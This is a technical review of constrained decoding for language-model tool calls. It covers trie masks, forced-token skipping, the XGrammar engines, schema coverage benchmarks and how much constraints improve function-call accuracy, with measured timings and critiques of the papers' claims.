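| `=` | argument name | allows only the listed values, or any text if there is no list |
| `,` | argument value | allows only the function's argument names again |
| `)` | the call | checks that all required arguments are there |

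If a required argument is missing when the model writes the closing bracket, the decoder replaces the bracket with a comma, and the model has to write another argument. It may add an optional argument first, but the call cannot end until every required one is present. If a required argument is a city and the user has never mentioned one, the model has to invent it.

The published rules leave some details open. After a comma, the decoder reuses the argument names it has already retrieved, but the rules do not remove names already used in the call, so a working version must stop `city` from appearing twice. It must also recognise that the comma in `"Lyon, France"` is part of the value.

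### The burger joint in Mountain View

In the paper's main example, a user wants a burger joint in Mountain View and then asks for other restaurants in the moderate price range. The documentation has no cuisine called "Burgers", so the right value is "American". Without a constraint, beam search ranked the candidate calls as follows:

| Rank | `cuisine` | `city` | `price_range` |
|---|---|---|---|
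| 1 | missing | Mountain View | moderate |
| 2 | Burgers | Mountain View | missing |
| 3 | American | Mountain View | missing |
| 4 | missing | missing | moderate |
| 5 | American | Mountain View | moderate |

The expected call ranked fifth. The model could evidently connect burgers with American food, since two of its candidates made that connection. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that "Burgers" scored higher because the word appears in the conversation.

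The constrained decoder stops the first and fourth candidates at their closing brackets because each lacks a required argument. After `cuisine=`, it allows only the five documented values (American, Mexican, Chinese, Indian and Italian), which excludes "Burgers".

The third candidate is faithful to the documentation but ignores the user's price range. It omits only `price_range`, which the documentation lists as optional, although the paper's text describes all four higher-ranked candidates as missing a required argument. A table of names and values gives no basis for ranking the fifth candidate above the third.

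The example comes from an initial analysis of 100 conversations from DSTC8, a dataset of dialogues between users and an assistant that has to call APIs. The model was a version of Alpaca, itself a fine-tuned LLaMA, and its prompt included the documentation and two examples. The right call was among the ten most probable candidates in 73% of cases but ranked first in only 41%. Among the top-ranked calls that were wrong, the errors were:

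| Error | Share of wrong calls (%) |
|---|---|
| wrong argument value | 33 |
| missing required argument | 24 |
| missing optional argument | 19 |
| hallucination | 14 |
| wrong argument name | 10 |

By their estimate, constraints from the documentation could fix 42% of these errors, 29% required a better understanding of the conversation, and the remaining 29% required both.

The 42% figure was too optimistic for this kind of model. With 59 wrong calls in 100, it implies a gain of about 25 points, but the constraint raised beam search accuracy on the full DSTC8 test set by less than 4 points. Blocking a wrong token helps only if the model's next choice and the rest of the call are right.

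### Skipping tokens that have only one option

Like ToolDec, FANTASE stores the permitted names in a trie, but when only one token is allowed, it adds that token without running the model. In the arithmetic example above, the only token allowed after `square` is an opening bracket, yet ToolDec's published algorithm still runs the model at that point.

The forward pass would be wasted because its result cannot affect the choice. If the mask allows a single token *a*, the feasible mass is just that token's own probability, and the rescaled probability is

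$$
\tilde{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)} = 1.
$$

When *a* is the only allowed token, greedy choice, sampling and beam search must all pick it, however low a probability the model gave it. `Restaurants_1` takes five tokens and normally five forward passes. If the only other documented package were `Hotels_2`, one pass would be enough to choose between them, and the remaining tokens would follow without further passes.

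The model still has to process the skipped tokens, because later choices depend on them, but it can process them together in its next forward pass. This adds little time, since on many machines most of a pass is spent reading the model's weights from memory. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) ran a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a laptop and found that a pass over eight tokens took only 1.6 times as long as a pass over one.

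The idea was already in use for JSON. LMSYS's *Fast JSON Decoding for Local LLMs with Compressed Finite State Machine* (2024) describes it as jump-forward decoding. In one example, the model writes `G` for a Hogwarts house, and the program completes `Gryffindor`.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues timed FANTASE with Alpaca-13B on DSTC8 and on API Bank, a similar set of conversations without examples in the prompt:

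| Seconds per sample | DSTC8 | API Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.32 | 5.85 |
| Greedy with constraint | 3.42 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 15.12 | 23.15 |
| Beam search with constraint | 6.33 | 10.27 |

The constrained version was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast with greedy decoding and 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast with beam search. The paper says that constrained beam search takes about as long as ordinary greedy decoding. This is roughly true on DSTC8, but on API Bank constrained beam search took 10.27 seconds, compared with 5.85 seconds for ordinary greedy decoding.

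Skipped tokens probably account for only part of the speed-up, because the time per sample also depends on how much the model writes. The unconstrained model took longer on API Bank than on DSTC8, even though API Bank's prompts are only a third as long and its expected calls are shorter, averaging 35 tokens against 46. It probably wrote more than the call because it had no examples to imitate, whereas a constrained model stops at the first closing bracket that the decoder accepts. The paper doesn't give output lengths, so it is hard to separate the effect of skipped tokens from that of shorter outputs.

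Newer measurements show each effect more clearly. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* by Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), a model had to name one of 1,000 tools. At the largest batch size, the server handled 219 requests per second with a constraint and 104 without one, because the constrained answers averaged 3.2 tokens and the unconstrained ones 8.7. Asadulaev compared two constrained versions of the same model on six JSON tasks. The version that only masked disallowed tokens took 3.34 seconds for all six, and the version that also skipped forced tokens, 28% of the total, took 2.41 seconds.

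### Forced text and token boundaries

Even when only one text is permitted, a decoder that skips ahead may not know how to divide that text into tokens. Models learn from text that a tokenizer has divided in one particular way, and an unusual division can change what they predict next. *SGLang* (2023) gives the forced text `{"summary": "` as an example. The tokenizer keeps `summary` whole, so a program that inserts `summa` and `ry` gives the model an unusual input.

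SGLang's solution is to insert the forced text as characters and then run the tokenizer over the whole text again, which adds about 4% to the computation, according to LMSYS. It is less clear how much the way forced text is divided into tokens matters in practice. In Asadulaev's test, 95% of the values matched the model's unconstrained answer when forced text followed the tokenizer's own division, and 93% did when it followed an arbitrary one. The test had only six outputs, so a gap this small could easily be chance.

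Token boundaries can also cause trouble without any skipping. Many models tend to end a JSON string with a single token that contains the closing quotation mark and the following comma. LMSYS warns that a constraint covering the string but not the comma blocks this token, and the model may then never end the string.

Some programs still don't skip forced tokens. The *backend guidance* page for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, lists this as a feature to add. According to a note in the code, the engine can always supply the forced text, but can supply it as tokens only for certain tokenizers.

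### Accuracy, and a second model to choose the call

To count as correct in the FANTASE tests, a call had to match the expected one completely, apart from the order of its arguments.

| Correct calls (%) | DSTC8 | API Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B, greedy | 37.63 | 24.06 |
| – with constraint | 42.33 | 56.64 |
| Alpaca-13B, beam search | 40.49 | 24.31 |
| – with constraint | 44.17 | 62.66 or 58.65 |
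| – with reranker | 46.42 | 33.33 |
| – with constraint and reranker | 48.88 | 64.41 |
| Fine-tuned 7B models, beam search | 47.44 | 50.53 |
| – with constraint | 62.78 | 67.17 |
| GPT-4 | 51.33 | 63.66 |

The paper gives two scores for constrained beam search on API Bank, 62.66 in the main results table and 58.65 in the table on removing the documentation. Its text reports a gain of 34.34 points over ordinary beam search, which matches the 58.65 score. The two scores differ by 16 of the 399 test conversations.

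The constraint helped Alpaca much more on API Bank than on DSTC8, probably again because of the prompt. DSTC8's prompt includes two examples that show the model the form of a call. On API Bank the decoder had to impose that form as well as the names, so much of the 32-point gain for greedy choice may come from correcting the form of the calls.

The constraint also helped fine-tuned models, which were 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca, each trained on the dataset in question. On DSTC8 it added 15 points to the fine-tuned model with beam search, but only 4 to the larger model, which was only prompted. Perhaps training had taught the smaller model what users want, so a larger share of its remaining errors were in names and listed values, where a mask can help.

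The reranker deals with cases like the restaurant example, where several candidates are faithful and the most probable one is not the best. It is RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, about a hundredth of Alpaca-13B's size. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. Alpaca-13B wrote several candidate calls for each training conversation, using beam search.
2. A program scored each candidate by how well it matched the expected call.
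3. RoBERTa learned to predict these scores from the conversation, the documentation and the candidate. Each batch contained the candidates for a single conversation, and the training rewarded both accurate scores and the right order.

For a new conversation, the reranker predicts a score for each of the decoder's four final candidates, and the highest-scoring one becomes the call. On DSTC8, the reranker alone did slightly better than the constraint alone, at 46.42% against 44.17%, and the two together reached 48.88%. On API Bank, the constraint mattered far more. The reranker added either 1.8 points to 62.66% or 5.8 points to 58.65%, depending on which of the two figures is correct.

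A reranker can only choose from the candidates it receives. Unlike the constraint, it also needs labelled training data. Its predictions may become less reliable when the APIs change, but Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that retraining such a small model takes few resources.

### When the documentation is only in the decoder

Since the lookup table already contains the names and values, a developer might leave the documentation out of the prompt. This would save an average of 766 tokens per request on DSTC8 and 266 on API Bank. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it:

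| Correct calls, greedy (%) | With documentation | Without | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC8 | 37.63 | 33.74 | −3.89 |
| DSTC8 with constraint | 42.33 | 40.70 | −1.63 |
| API Bank | 24.06 | 4.76 | −19.30 |
| API Bank with constraint | 56.64 | 22.81 | −33.83 |

Results with beam search were similar. On DSTC8, removing the documentation hurt the constrained model very little, and it still beat the unconstrained model that had the documentation. However, the prompt kept the two examples, which showed related calls, so the model had information beyond the mask.

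On API Bank, where the prompt then contained only the instructions and the conversation, the constrained model lost 34 points. It kept 40% of its accuracy, while the unconstrained model kept 20%. The mask restricted which names the model could write next, but it provided no information about what a function does or, before the model had chosen a function, which arguments it would need. ToolDec's good result on the movie database is consistent with this, because that prompt kept its instructions for reasoning and the movie APIs have descriptive names.

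### Model size, long lists and access

The largest model used with FANTASE had 13 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned ones had 7 billion. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues expect larger models to gain less accuracy, because such models make fewer of the errors that a constraint prevents. They also expect the relative speed-up to stay about the same, because the number of positions with only one option depends on the documentation, not the model. They tested neither prediction.

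Each test conversation also came with a short list of relevant APIs, so the experiments give little evidence about choosing from thousands. Building a trie for a long list takes little time. In Xu and Bouyarmane's measurements, a trie of tokens took 4.5 milliseconds to build for 100 tool names and 369 milliseconds for 10,000. A trie of single characters took 31 and 52 milliseconds. The character trie has more initial overhead because the program must work out which tokens fit at each point, but its build time grows more slowly because names that start with the same characters share that part of the trie. Both kinds of trie lead to the same output. Commercial services still limit the length of closed lists, and Xu and Bouyarmane put OpenAI's limit at 1,000 values.

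The decoder must also be able to change the model's token probabilities. OpenAI's interface did not provide them at the time, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear in the FANTASE tests only for comparison. Developers who use a closed model can use only the constraints its provider offers.

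## Making the token check fast: XGrammar and XGrammar-2

ToolDec and FANTASE mostly restricted names and listed values, and a trie of these gives the few tokens allowed next. Enforcing a whole JSON schema, with nested objects, lists, numbers and free text, takes more work. The simplest checker tests every token at each step, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a checker of this kind took 65.8 milliseconds per step for general JSON.

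That is only about half a microsecond per token in the vocabulary. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 6 milliseconds to produce a token on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, so the check would take roughly ten times as long as the model. XGrammar, the open-source engine that the paper introduces, cut the check to 0.018 milliseconds.

### Why nested data needs a stack

A finite-state machine stores only its current state, which is enough for a flat call like `get_forecast` with a fixed set of fields. But general JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. For example, the text needs another closing bracket after `[["Lyon"]`, but another one after `["Lyon"]` would be an error. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets.

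A context-free grammar describes such structures with rules that can refer to each other and to themselves. These three rules cover strings and lists of any depth:

```text
value   →  string  or  list
list    →  "["  value, then any number of  ("," value), then  "]"
string  →  quotation mark, characters, quotation mark
```

A program can check a text against the grammar using a pushdown automaton, which consists of a stack and a small finite-state machine for each rule. When the list rule calls for a value, the program puts its current position on the stack and moves to the value rule. Once the value is complete, it takes that position off the stack and continues the list from there.

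The stack can grow to any height, so a program cannot compute the masks for every possible stack in advance. Many tool schemas have no recursive rules, so a program can avoid the stack by converting each of them into one large finite-state machine. Outlines does this, which helps explain its long compilation times. Geng and colleagues measured a median of 8 seconds for schemas with 30 to 100 fields.

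### XGrammar: most of the mask in advance

Most tokens can be checked without the stack. Inside a string, for example, the token `Paris` is valid and a raw line break is invalid, wherever the string appears. Dong and colleagues call such tokens context-independent. The token `"]`, however, ends the string and then closes a list, so checking it requires the stack to determine whether the string is in a list, where the token is valid, or in an object, where it is not. For Llama 3.1 and general JSON, 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens depend on the stack in this way.

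XGrammar uses this as follows:

1. During compilation, it tests the vocabulary at each position in each rule and stores which tokens are valid, invalid or undecided.
2. It also works out what can follow each rule. In JSON, no string is ever followed by a round bracket, so the token `")` is invalid inside any string. This step reduces the undecided tokens from 1,134 to 120.
3. During generation, it looks up the stored result for the current position and tests only the undecided tokens against the full stack.
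4. When the model has chosen a token, it updates the stack.

The stored results take up little space because XGrammar lists either the valid tokens or the invalid ones, whichever are fewer. Inside a string it stores the few invalid tokens, and after an opening brace the few valid ones. This reduced the memory for general JSON from 160 megabytes to 0.46. XGrammar also avoids repeated work during compilation by testing tokens in alphabetical order. After testing `read`, it can go back to that point and test only the remaining letters of `reader` and `ready`.

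Dong and colleagues added the techniques one at a time and measured the time per mask:

| Checker | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Tests the whole vocabulary | 65.776 |
| + merges equivalent positions in the grammar | 38.280 |
| + stores results in advance | 0.154 |
| + folds short rules into the rules that use them | 0.035 |
| + works out what can follow each rule | 0.018 |

The remaining work can run on the computer's main processor while the model runs on the graphics chip. The two have to meet just before the choice of the next token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) expresses the time for one step as

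$$
T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{model}},\, T_{\text{mask}}) + T_{\text{sync}} + T_{\text{select}},
$$

where the last two terms are the time to bring the two processors together and the time to pick a token. As long as the check is shorter than the forward pass, it adds nothing to the first term. Compilation can similarly run while the model is reading the prompt.

The paper's claim of near-zero overhead comes from a test with Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, with prompts averaging 139 tokens and answers averaging 53. Enforcing a JSON schema raised the time per output token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request and from 9.0 to 9.2 for a batch of 16. Time per output token normally excludes everything before the first token, including any wait for grammar compilation to finish after the prompt has been processed.

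XGrammar's reported lead over other engines also depends on the task. On a desktop machine with an AMD Ryzen 9 processor and an RTX 4090 graphics card, it took less than 0.04 milliseconds per token. This was over 100 times as fast as the best of the other engines on general JSON, but at most 3 times as fast on JSON schemas, which tool calls use. The other engines were Outlines, lm-format-enforcer and the one built into llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. For a tool-calling service, it is more useful to compare engines within the same serving program. In SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B took 44.2 milliseconds per token with Outlines and 6.8 with XGrammar.

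### A time account for one call

The time for a whole call is roughly

$$
T = C + (N - S)\,(F + U),
$$

where *C* is the compilation time, *N* the number of tokens in the call, *S* the number of forced tokens that the program skips, *F* the time for a forward pass and *U* the part of the check that the forward pass doesn't hide. If the check starts only after the forward pass, *U* is the whole check. If they run side by side, *U* is whatever is left of the check when the forward pass ends.

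Take a call of 60 tokens and a forward pass of 20 milliseconds, with a grammar that is already compiled. The numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Calculation | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 × 20 | 1,200 |
| 50 ms check, after the forward pass | 60 × (20 + 50) | 4,200 |
| 50 ms check, alongside it | 60 × (20 + 30) | 3,000 |
| 0.05 ms check, after the forward pass | 60 × (20 + 0.05) | 1,203 |
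| 0.05 ms check, 25 forced tokens skipped | 35 × (20 + 0.05) | 702 |

Running a slow check alongside the model helps, but the call still takes two and a half times as long as an unconstrained one. With a fast check, running it alongside the model saves only 3 milliseconds over the whole call, and there is no point in making the check even faster. Skipping forced tokens, which also contributed to FANTASE's speed-up, saves much more time with a fast check. The saving shown in the table is slightly too large, because the model still has to process the skipped tokens in its next pass.

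Compiling the grammar can also add a lot of time. If the grammar is new and takes one second to compile, the fourth case goes from 1,203 to 2,203 milliseconds. A service with one fixed schema compiles it only once, but an agent's list of tools may change with every request, so it may have to compile a new grammar each time.

### XGrammar-2: constraints that begin with a tag

*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the engine for agents, partly because an agent's output is rarely a single JSON object. The model may reason, write to the user, call a tool and then write more text, and a JSON constraint on the whole output would forbid everything except the call.

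A structural tag solves this by switching the constraint on only when the model begins a marked section. Suppose the model writes "Let me check." and then calls `get_forecast`:

1. At first the engine allows free text and watches for the opening tags of all available tools.
2. The model writes the opening tag for `get_forecast`, and the engine switches to the grammar for that function's arguments.
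3. The mask applies until the arguments and any closing tag are complete.
4. The engine returns to free text, and the model can continue writing or call another tool.

XGrammar-2 watches for many tags at once by combining them into a single finite-state machine, using a 1975 text-search method. A developer could write the same behaviour as an ordinary grammar, but it would need a rule for every partly written tag. With 100 tags, such a grammar took 15.5 seconds to compile, compared with 2.0 seconds for XGrammar-2's version.

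The choice of tag affects what the constraint covers. If each tag includes a full function name, as in the paper's example, a call with an invented name matches no tag and would seem to count as free text. A developer could prevent this by starting the constraint before the name, so that the mask covers the name too.

XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* page lists ready-made structural tags for about twenty families of model formats, including those of Llama, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. The developer can let the model choose whether to call a tool, require at least one call, require a particular tool, or forbid calls altogether. By default, the engine recognises a marker by its text, even if the model writes it as several ordinary tokens. Some programs that read the output recognise only the marker's dedicated token and would miss such a call, so the developer can choose to require that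 token.

### Reusing parts of a compiled grammar

The other problem was compilation. XGrammar stores compiled grammars, but a stored grammar only helps if a later request has exactly the same tools. Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with a random selection from a pool of 1,908 tools:

| Tools per request | Whole grammars reused (%) | Parts of grammars reused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.2 |
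| 100 | 0 | 79.9 |
| 500 | 0 | 95.6 |

Even though the requests were random, most of the parts in a long tool list had already appeared in an earlier request. Requests to a real service would probably overlap more.

XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks separately for each grammar rule. It computes a fingerprint for each rule's finite-state machine from the machine's structure and the fingerprints of the rules it refers to. If two tools each take a date argument, for example, the rules for those arguments get the same fingerprint, and the second tool can reuse the first tool's masks. If different text can follow the rule in the second tool, the engine rechecks only the tokens that this might affect.

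Two further changes reduce the work before the first token. While the model processes the prompt, XGrammar-2 computes only a fixed number of masks, choosing those that take longest to compute. It computes the others when they are needed during generation, which avoids much of the work for tools that the model doesn't call. It also handles repetition with a counter, so a list with up to 1,000 items doesn't need a separate set of positions for each item.

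These changes move some work from compilation to generation. On JSONSchemaBench schemas, they cut the average time to prepare a schema from 4,960 milliseconds to 5.4, but raised the average time to generate a mask from 0.046 milliseconds to 0.126. Computing masks on demand brought preparation time down to 612 milliseconds, reusing parts brought it to 535, and the counter brought it to 5.4. The counter's large effect comes from some schemas with very long repetitions, so a typical schema probably gains less from it than the averages suggest.

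Li and colleagues tested tool calls using functions and conversations from the CONFETTI dataset, running each engine on a single thread of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor. XGrammar-2 compiled the grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar took over 1,000 milliseconds. A third engine, llguidance, the checker inside Guidance, took about 0.25 milliseconds per token with OpenAI's Harmony format and over 1 millisecond with Llama's.

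The XGrammar-2 paper reports timings of whole requests in SGLang on an RTX 5090 graphics card, using four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and the tool-calling tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard. XGrammar-2 was about seven times as fast as XGrammar and at most 6% slower than unconstrained generation, an overhead the paper calls "near-zero". Small models are a demanding test because their forward passes are short, which leaves little time to run the token check in parallel. The sevenfold speedup probably comes mainly from faster grammar compilation, so a service that reuses the same tool list would not benefit from it.

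The comparison with llguidance on whole requests is hard to interpret because llguidance produced empty outputs with Qwen3-0.6B and made Llama-3.1-8B drift from English into other languages. This looks like a fault in how SGLang and llguidance worked together, since masking alone should not cause these problems when the constraint allows free text.

### Speed and the share of schemas that work

An engine can save time by ignoring parts of the schema, so a speed test is of little use without a test of which schemas the engine can enforce. JSONSchemaBench measured both. Its authors include developers of Guidance, which came out ahead, so it is not fully independent.

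Geng and colleagues timed the engines with Llama-3.1-8B on an A100, an older data-centre chip, running one request at a time. XGrammar did not work with llama.cpp, so they compared it with Guidance on a slower program, Hugging Face Transformers. To measure coverage, they had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write one answer for each schema and counted the answers that satisfied their schemas. An engine also failed if it took more than 40 seconds to compile the schema or generate the answer.

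| Engine | ms per token, llama.cpp | ms per token, Transformers | Valid, function calls (%) | Valid, 30–100 fields (%) | Valid, 100–500 fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.4 | – | 90 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 6.4 | 36.9 | 96 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp's own | 30.0 | – | 95 | 57 | 39 |
| Outlines | 30.3 | – | 95 | 29 | 3 |
| XGrammar | – | 66.8 | 93 | 52 | 28 |

The timings are for function-call schemas, where the engines differ little in coverage. On large schemas, even the best engine produced valid output less than half the time. On the larger schemas, Outlines did worse than unconstrained generation, mostly because it timed out.

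Guidance's lead over XGrammar comes largely from skipping tokens, which reduces the number of forward passes. On Transformers, it skipped about 17 of the 41 tokens in a typical answer. Its time works out to about 62 milliseconds for each of the roughly 24 tokens the model had to choose, close to XGrammar's 66.8, so the two checkers were about equally fast per chosen token.

The engines also fail in different ways. Geng and colleagues ran them on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 43 usable categories, each covering one feature of the language. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories but allowed output that the schema forbids in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and allowed forbidden output in 1. A developer who wants faithful calls is better off with a compilation error, because a loosely enforced schema looks the same as a fully enforced one until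 an invalid call gets through.

These results are for versions from late 2024. The XGrammar-2 paper reports speeds on the same schemas but not coverage, so it is unclear how much coverage has improved. Some gaps remain. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* page, which documents the company's Dynamo serving software, warns that recent XGrammar versions reject schemas whose text patterns use lookahead, which checks what comes next. As a workaround, the page suggests turning off enforcement of that tool's arguments.

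The best recent speed test from outside the engine teams is in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). It compared vLLM with and without a JSON constraint on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at several batch sizes, with five repeats each. The prediction, recorded in advance, was that the constraint would at least halve tokens per second at batch sizes of 8 and above. The constraint actually slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. This is far better than predicted, but the largest slowdown would take about a fifth of a service's capacity, which is not near-zero overhead.

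### Large batches

A server usually processes many requests together in each forward pass, but every constrained request needs its own mask. If a single thread handles 128 such requests, checks of 0.05 milliseconds each take 6.4 milliseconds in total and still finish during a 20-millisecond forward pass. Checks of 1 millisecond each would take 128 milliseconds and slow down the whole batch. These numbers are again illustrative, and an engine can spread the checks over several threads.

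The measured speed differences between engines grow with batch size. With Llama-3.1-8B, XGrammar-2 produced 96 tokens per second for a single request, and XGrammar produced 83. At a batch size of 128, the figures were 1,938 and 738. In the original XGrammar tests, some of the other engines' requests in batches of 32 hit a ten-minute time limit.

Even faster checkers could still be useful here. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), Li, Dong and colleagues, a different group from the one behind XGrammar-2, removed the undecided tokens altogether. They proved that, for each token, a finite-state machine can recognise exactly those stacks on which the token is valid. They combine these machines during preparation, so that a single pass over the stack gives the complete mask, however large the vocabulary (Gemma 3's already has 262,000 tokens). Their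 method produced masks up to 30 times as fast as the best earlier method for JSON schemas and up to 700 times as fast for programming languages. Preparation can be slow for complex grammars, and the benefit for ordinary tool calls is probably small. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) describes XGrammar-2's overhead on JSON schemas as already negligible.

Skipping forced tokens has the opposite pattern. As Asadulaev points out, it helps when a server handles few requests at a time.

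### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also reduces the number of forward passes. A small, fast model called the drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. Standard speculative decoding changes the speed but not the probabilities of the possible outputs.

Under a constraint, each drafted token needs its own mask, because every token changes which tokens are allowed next. According to *FactorSpec* (2026), engines like XGrammar need only a few microseconds each to fill in a mask, move the grammar forward by one token, or move it back. The larger problem is that the drafter proposes tokens without using the grammar, so the mask often blocks them.

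Shin and Van Durme (2021) used an early version of the idea, without masks during drafting, in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*. They ran OpenAI's Codex over the internet, where adding one token at a time required a separate request for each token. Instead, they let the model write a complete answer, cut it off at the first invalid token and had the model continue from there. On questions about a calendar, this was about four times as fast as choosing the most likely valid token at each step, with nearly the same accuracy (76% against 75%).

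In *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, Zhang and Arora (2026) use the grammar as a second drafter. Wherever the grammar allows only one continuation, their program adds that text to the draft, and the large model accepts it without checking. On Google's TPU v7x chips, this raised the average number of tokens per pass from 2.06 to 5.43 for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Across three kinds of drafter, generation became 2.66 to 2.81 times as fast with one request at a time and 1.14 to 1.70 times as fast with 64. The task suited the method because every answer was a character profile with fixed keys and fixed indentation. A tool call with one long free-text argument would gain much less.

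The method has two drawbacks. Before each step, the main processor has to wait for the accepted tokens and plan the next draft, which leaves the TPU briefly idle. This also delayed ordinary text requests in the same batch, whose time per token rose by 7% to 42%. The outputs can also change, because the program divides forced text into tokens in the tokenizer's standard way, while the model might have divided it differently. When it chose its own tokens, Qwen3.5-0.8B wrote its indentation one space at a time and used about 40% more tokens overall, so part of the speed-up comes from shorter token sequences.

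### Filling fixed choices in parallel

If all the values in a call come from fixed lists, a model doesn't have to write it token by token. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes a text and a set of questions and answers all the questions at once. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) describes three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a score on a scale. Each answer comes with probabilities.

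In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder (Almeida, 2026) reports that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. The company says this is 40 to 200 times as fast as language models of similar ability on such tasks. Almeida says that Jev cannot make type errors, because the developer defines the possible answers in advance, and that it "can't" hallucinate.

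Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, argues that ordinary models can achieve much of Jev's speed. A program can supply all the fixed text up to the answer, have the model generate a single token under a mask, and batch several such questions together. The company compares Jev with models that write out a whole JSON object. Goedecke also objects to the claim about hallucination, since Jev can still pick "red" when asked for the colour of the sky.

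In a `get_forecast` call, Jev could choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It does not generate text, so it could not write the city's name, and the developer would have to supply a list of cities to choose from.

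## Valid calls that are still wrong: function-calling tests under a schema

A fast engine can keep every call within its schema with little delay. Three studies from 2026 used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard to measure how much this improves call accuracy.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

Version 3 of the leaderboard has 3,951 single-turn tasks and 1,000 longer conversations, according to *LoopTool* (2025). Patil and colleagues combined functions chosen by experts with functions and requests contributed by users. The users' tasks are labeled "live".

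For a single-turn task, a program splits the model's call into the function name, the argument names and the values, and compares each with a reference. The reference can list several acceptable values for an argument. For a request for tomorrow's weather in Lyon, in Fahrenheit, it might contain:

```text
function:  get_forecast
city:      "Lyon" or "Lyon, France"
units:     "fahrenheit"
```

`get_forecast(units="fahrenheit", city="Lyon")` passes because the order of the arguments doesn't matter. `get_forecast(city="Lyon", units="celsius")` satisfies the schema but fails because the units are wrong, and it gets no partial credit for the correct city. In the longer conversations, the leaderboard runs the calls in a simulated environment and checks its state after each turn. Other tasks test whether the model refrains from making a call when it should.

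*Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be almost perfect on the experts' single calls and still fail the conversations, which are harder. In an example from *Switchcraft* (2026), a user wants to trade 150 shares at the current market price. The model should look up the price, 457.23, and then place the order. The order would still be valid if the model skipped the lookup and wrote 557.23, or if it ordered 1,500 shares, because the schema only requires numbers.

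*Switchcraft* reports that the leaderboard's checker rejects some correct calls, such as those that omit an argument whose default is the expected value or list the right items in a different order. On 2,351 single-turn tasks, GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% with this checker and 86.7% with a more lenient one, which accepted 67 of the roughly 373 calls that the original had rejected. The gap was much larger on 60,000 tasks from xLAM, a dataset the original checker was not built for. There the same model scored 17.4% with the original and 82.3% with the lenient one. A comparison of two methods under the same checker is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

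### The same models with and without a schema

*Inference for Reasoning Models* most directly compares function calls written in a model's native format with calls written under a schema constraint. It tested models from four families on simple Python functions, with 40 tasks per model in each of five runs.

| Model | Valid, native (%) | Valid, constrained (%) | Correct, native (%) | Correct, constrained (%) |
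|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | 100 | 52.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 54.5 | 54.5 |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls, and the constraint changed nothing. For Qwen3, it repaired the 15.5% of calls that had broken the format, but accuracy rose by only 5.5 points. If the constraint did not change the other calls, about a third of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of those valid from the start. The model probably broke the format more often on tasks that were harder for it.

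The table leaves out the fourth family because the test's parser could not read that family's format. The parser counted only 20.5% of the family's calls as valid, but it scored the family as correctly abstaining in 97.5% of the cases where no call should be made, because it treated unreadable calls as no call.

### Naming the function first

In Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, the main variable is how long a model reasons before it writes the call. The test has 200 leaderboard tasks, each with two to four functions to choose from. The model reasons for a fixed number of tokens and then writes the call as JSON. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as percentages of all tasks:

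| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Nonexistent function | Wrong existing function | Wrong arguments | No readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

When the model did not reason, a schema constraint would have prevented the calls to nonexistent functions and the unreadable JSON, which together made up 6% of the results. It might also have prevented some of the wrong arguments. The most common error was calling the wrong existing function, which a schema allows. Adding 32 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence, almost eliminated that error.

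Qi concludes that long reasoning leads the model to make wrong calls. After 256 tokens of reasoning, for example, it answered a weather question with a call to `photosynthesis.process`. But both Qwen models always used their full token budget, so the text may have run on into a different question. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped early, was less affected. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% with 32 tokens to 66.5% with 256, still far above the 29.5% it reached without reasoning.

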